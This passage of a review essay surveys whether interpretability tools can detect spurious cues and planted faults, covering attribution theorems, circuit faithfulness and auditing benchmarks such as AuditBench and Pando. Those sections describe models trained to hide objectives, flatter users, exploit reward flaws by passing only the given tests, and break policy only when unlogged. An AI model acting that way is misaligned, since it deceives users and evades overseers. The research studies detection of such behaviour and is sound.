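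Nobody knows the true pathways of a trained model, so it is hard to measure how often the misleading case occurs. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, another preprint, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways are inactive on every test sentence, so they don't change the model's answers, and switching them off shows which interventions depended on them. One task was to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The paper tested distributed alignment search, the method that adjusts a direction until patching it works. When the planted pathways produced visibly unusual activity in individual neurons, they supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of the method's successes on this task.

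The distance between the patched activity and natural activity did not help identify these cases. On the same task, interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to look more natural than the others. Liu and Chen did better with a test that forces later neurons back into their usual range and measures how much of the decision disappears. But this test became unreliable when each neuron in a planted pathway stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unusual.

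In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. This supports the argument that such illusions are uncommon, at least the kind the test can detect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammar task, but only when the researchers kept the search from using the directions that actually carry the information.

### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

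Researchers usually choose between circuits by their faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, a preprint by six of the researchers who did the work on error agreement, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more faithful circuit also better reproduces the network's behaviour. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same search method. For each pair, they measured faithfulness on 100 prompts, here as the closeness of the circuit's probabilities to the network's, and behaviour on 100 other prompts, mostly as the share of answers on which circuit and network agreed. A misranking is a pair in which the more faithful circuit reproduces the network's behaviour less well.

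The table shows the share of misranked pairs across four tasks in trained language models, including the John-and-Mary task. The columns show how the researchers replaced activity when computing faithfulness. They always used resampling to measure behaviour.

| Search method | Resampling | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
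| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

When resampling led to the wrong choice of circuit, that circuit was only slightly worse, by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points of behaviour. Differences of that size on 100 prompts may be partly due to chance. Zeroing could lead to much worse choices. When Geng and colleagues randomly edited a known circuit for the task of completing a year, zeroing misranked 53.4% of pairs, and the preferred circuit was on average 25.5 points worse. But none of the replacement methods was always the safest. When the known John-and-Mary circuit was compared with edited versions of it, using averages misranked 33.9% of pairs and zeroing only 3.9%.

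Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to "context distortion". A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the network. Replacing those signals changes the conditions under which the circuit works, so the faithfulness score may favour the circuit that works best with the replacements. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the network's real signals on some of the excluded connections. In 96 pairs, some restoration gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score. In 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, which makes chance reversals more likely, but a restoration counted as successful only if it also worked on a second set of prompts.

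"Better" has a limited meaning here, because the behaviour score itself comes from circuits running on replaced activity. The score also barely reflects mistakes on the John-and-Mary task. At the error rate that Zhang and colleagues measured, GPT-2 would make about one mistake in 100 sentences, so a circuit could do better in the comparison without reproducing any of GPT-2's errors.

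## Can explanations find a spurious cue that nobody suspected?

Explanations sometimes find a cue that nobody suspected, such as the "@@" that disrupted a model's character count, but in controlled tests, experiments using only inputs and outputs have usually done as well or better. Finding an unsuspected cue is the hardest test of an explanation and the most important, because researchers can check a suspected cue, such as the hospital's mark, without an explanation by changing it in the input.

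Lee and colleagues use a hypothetical translation example to illustrate how explanations might reveal a cue that nobody suspected. Suppose nobody had thought of gender bias in translation. Researchers who found that a model's internal features for gender and profession were entangled could still write test sentences about female doctors, even if the training data contained none. But Lee and colleagues compare four families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, and conclude that none yet makes claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

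To test whether explanations can reveal a spurious cue that nobody suspected, researchers plant a cue or a fault in a network and give the network to someone who doesn't know what they planted.

### Planted tags, stripes and blurs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three cues in images of hands, knees and dogs: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. Each cue appeared only in images of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty. To check whether a network relied on a cue, the researchers added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They called the network "spurious" if more than 85% of these images moved to the cue's class, and "normal" if fewer than 10% moved for every cue and class.

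The tests covered three kinds of explanation. The first was heatmaps, which four of the methods produced. The second was a concept method, TCAV, which measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user defined in advance. The third was a ranking of the training images by their influence on a given answer.

The researchers compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity on which two random images score close to 0 and identical images score 1. For the tag, the table gives the range of scores across the four methods. The "ideal" heatmap highlights only the tag.

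| Heatmaps compared | What the comparison tests | Hands | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, and the ideal | can the method show a known cue? | 0.65–0.81 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Spurious and normal networks, both on untagged images | would ordinary images look normal? | 0.35–0.75 | 0.39–0.64 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the ideal | does the method raise false alarms? | 0.46–0.61 | 0.73–0.81 |

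The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network did not. With one method, plain gradients, the dog heatmaps of the normal network were closer to the ideal than those of the spurious network (0.76 versus 0.71). A bright patch over a tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

In the second row, the similarity was at most 0.42 for three of the four methods, which is weak by Adebayo and colleagues' own scale, so the two networks' heatmaps did differ. This makes the row less clear support for their conclusion that heatmaps of ordinary images do not reveal an unknown cue. But someone inspecting a single network has no normal network to compare it with, and a difference between two heatmaps doesn't show which cue is responsible.

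The blur was hard to detect with heatmaps, even for someone who knew about it. When the tag and the stripe were on TCAV's list of concepts, TCAV detected them with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but the blur was hard to detect with TCAV too. When the cue was not on the list, the scores for the other concepts did not reliably distinguish a spurious network from a normal one.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told some participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

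| Explanation shown | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the cues and saw TCAV's results rejected the spurious network. Explanations made uninformed participants more cautious about it, but their rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential training images also gave the normal network a 3. The warning about cues also had the drawback of lowering the normal network's median rating from 4 to 3 among people who saw either TCAV's results or no explanation, though it stayed at 4 among those who saw heatmaps.

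### A classifier in place of the human reader

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objecting that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. In one of their tests, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the first comparison in the table of heatmaps, where a perfect method scored 1.

They asked instead whether an explanation contains any information about the network's reliance on a cue, even information a person can't see. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means it did no better than guessing. The images came from two collections of simple computer-generated shapes.

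| Explanation | First collection: square | First collection: stripe | First collection: noise | Second collection: square | Second collection: stripe | Second collection: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Concepts | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Every score was above chance. In the second collection, the classifier nearly always identified a spurious network from a heatmap, even when the image lacked the cue and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would have alerted a person.

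This shows that the explanations contain some useful information, but not that the methods can find an unknown cue. The classifier learned from 70 networks that relied on the same cue as the networks in the test, and somebody had to plant that cue and label those networks. The forecasts from attention heads in the bracket experiments had the same limitation. A classifier that learned from squares and stripes and then detected reliance on noise would be much better evidence, but the study reports no such test. Even if a classifier correctly judged that a network relied on a spurious cue, that judgement wouldn't identify the cue.

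### What an attribution cannot show

Some failures of heatmaps follow from mathematics. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods with two properties that are often presented as advantages. A method is complete if its scores for one input add up to

output for this input − average output for the baseline inputs.

The baseline may be an all-black image or a sample of the training data. A method is linear if each feature's score depends only on that feature's own contribution whenever the network just adds up separate contributions from its features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties.

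A network whose only feature is the brightness of the mark shows the problem. Suppose the mark has brightness 1 in the scan and 0 in the baseline. Completeness then requires the feature's score to equal the network's output at 1 minus its output at 0.

| Output as brightness goes from 0 to 1 | Score | Does a small change near 1 alter the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | yes |
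| Reaches 1 halfway, then stays there | 1 | no |
| Reaches 1 halfway, then falls back to 0 | 0 | yes |
| Stays at 0 | 0 | no |

Someone who knows only the score can't tell the first network from the second, or the third from the fourth. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens for any complete and linear method. Suppose we use the scores to decide whether a network responds to a feature near its present value. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed chance of a correct "yes" and specificity the guaranteed chance of a correct "no". Then

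sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

and a coin toss already achieves 1.

The theorem requires the baseline to include values outside the range of changes we are asking about. It also requires the class of possible networks to include ones that behave in any chosen way near the input and follow a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

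This result covers the worst case, and the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, though, so they don't show how well a heatmap would do on a mark that covers hundreds of pixels.

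The theorem still allows these methods to answer an important question, which is how much the network relies on the mark. If the baseline is the same scan without the mark, only the mark's pixels differ, and their Integrated Gradients scores add up to exactly the change in output when the mark is removed. That sum correctly measures the reliance. But this requires the same scan with and without the mark, and anyone who has both can get the same number by running the network on each.

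The theorem doesn't rule out every approach. Any of these methods works if the network is linear, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Running the network on many altered inputs also works if the output can't change too abruptly, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that testing ten pixels of a watermark with more than 90% sensitivity takes about 20,000 runs. The theorem doesn't apply to circuits and sparse autoencoders if they don't produce complete and linear scores, but they may still be unreliable.

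*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features, such as the lesion and the mark, can be faithful, stable and complete. Equally accurate models may rely on different features, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one model to the next. That instability is desirable for diagnosing one network, because the aim is to learn which of the two features this network uses.

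### Language models with hidden behaviours

More recent tests use language models and make the search harder by giving the investigator no list of cues to choose from. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden fault, and others try to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were rewarded. Four teams are too few to show how much any particular tool contributed, and people can't replay a game once they know the answer.

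Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and also trained them not to confess. The behaviours included flattering users and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in every condition and got one additional tool in each. It made ten guesses at the end of a run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

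| Tool added to ordinary chat | Does it use the model's internals? | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, from many generated prompts | no | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message, from many generated prompts | no | 53.2% |
| The model continues an answer whose first words are fixed, from many generated prompts | no | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, another auditing agent | no | 30.9% |
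| Steering towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked on inputs and outputs. They succeeded because a second model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. Without those prompts, the tools were no better than ordinary chat.

The effect of the five internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the models, including which of two kinds of training against confession they had used. Among models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents describing it, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% with the weaker kind and lowered it by 3.5 percentage points with the stronger. Among models that had learned from example conversations, the tools made almost no difference with the weaker kind and lowered the rate by 3.8 points with the stronger.

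In one case, a sparse autoencoder helped the agent find a behaviour that it usually missed with chat alone. The model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, because features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. However, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with two of the tools that only generated prompts, so ordinary testing could also reveal the behaviour.

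The benchmark counts a run with nine wrong guesses and one right one as a success, and every model in it has a fault, so the results don't show how often the agent would report a fault in a model that has none. Models steered towards honesty often claimed faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

### Do the tools add anything to ten examples?

A tool may seem to reveal a hidden rule when the investigator could have learned the rule just by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to separate what a tool reveals from what the model would say if asked. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each model followed a randomly generated rule using one to four of the fields. A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, a third to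 give a false explanation naming other fields, and a third learned no explanation.

An investigator built from two larger language models received ten of a model's decisions and sometimes one tool's output for the same ten cases. It then predicted the model's decisions in 90 other cases. The table gives its accuracy.

| Information beyond the ten decisions | Model gives no explanation | Model explains truthfully | Model explains falsely |
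|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Only gradients and relevance patching, a related way of estimating how much each field contributes to the decision, gave a consistent gain. When the model's own explanations were truthful, they worked better than any tool. An ordinary program with no access to the model's internals was 76.3% to 78.5% accurate, slightly below relevance patching. It was given only the ten decisions and the fact that the rule was a decision tree, and it searched for trees that fit those decisions.

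Accuracy understates how much relevance patching helped, because predicting a decision requires exact thresholds as well as the right fields. For the models without explanations, Zhong and colleagues also scored how well the investigator named the fields in the rule, with 100 meaning none missed and none wrongly added. Relevance patching raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4, while autoencoder features raised it only to 63.2. Naming the field matters most when searching for an unsuspected cue, because a researcher who knows the field can vary it and measure the effect.

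The difference between the tools seems to come from what they respond to. Whether a field was part of the rule explained more than half of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but at most about 2% of the variation in scores from tools that didn't use gradients. Those scores mostly reflected which field it was, regardless of its role in the decision. Combining gradients with a sparse autoencoder also lost the useful signal. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the investigator, and it found only small gains over relevance patching.

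Ten decisions are very few, and the investigator couldn't choose which cases to see. With only three decisions, relevance patching's lead grew to about ten percentage points, and it shrank as the number of examples increased. So the tools help most when tests are expensive or few. They are less useful for a scan classifier that a hospital can run as often as it likes, provided somebody has an idea of which inputs to try.

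It is also uncertain how closely planted faults resemble natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues warn that results can change with the method used to plant the fault, as happened in *AuditBench*, and that a tool's success may not carry over to behaviour that arises in ordinary training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports no clear gain from internal tools in a test on naturally occurring behaviour, and treats this as an open problem for the design of both the tools and the agents. Sheshadri and colleagues, whose own agents used a small model, expect more capable agents to need less help.

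### What the reader has to supply

An explanation can reveal only the cues that its method can represent. A heatmap shows which parts of an image a network responds to, so it can highlight a tag in the corner. If the network relies on blur, the heatmap can at most highlight the background, and a reader may reasonably conclude that the network relies on the grass. TCAV can test only the concepts someone has listed, and a sparse autoencoder can show only the features in its dictionary.

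The reader then has to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. One model in *AuditBench* cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder found features closely related to this behaviour, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The agent also misread evidence in plain English, mistaking another model's growing enthusiasm for flattery even though summaries of its conversations described the enthusiasm directly.

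Even when a hypothesis about the cue is correct, someone must still judge whether the network should use it. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that this takes expert knowledge of the task. In their experiments, they already knew the cue was spurious because they had planted it. In the SHIFT study, people made this judgement when they marked features as irrelevant to a profession. A radiologist would have to decide whether a chest drain is a sign of a collapsed lung or a trace of its treatment, because this can't be determined by measuring the network.

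One *Pando* scenario is about whether a model will violate a safety policy. Its fields include how risky the request is, whether the user has authorisation, and whether anyone is logging the model's actions. Relevance patching scores each field in the same way. A high score for authorisation may mean the model is following a sensible rule, while a high score for logging may mean it breaks the policy only when nobody is logging its actions. A reader can recognise that second behaviour as a fault only by knowing what the policy is for.
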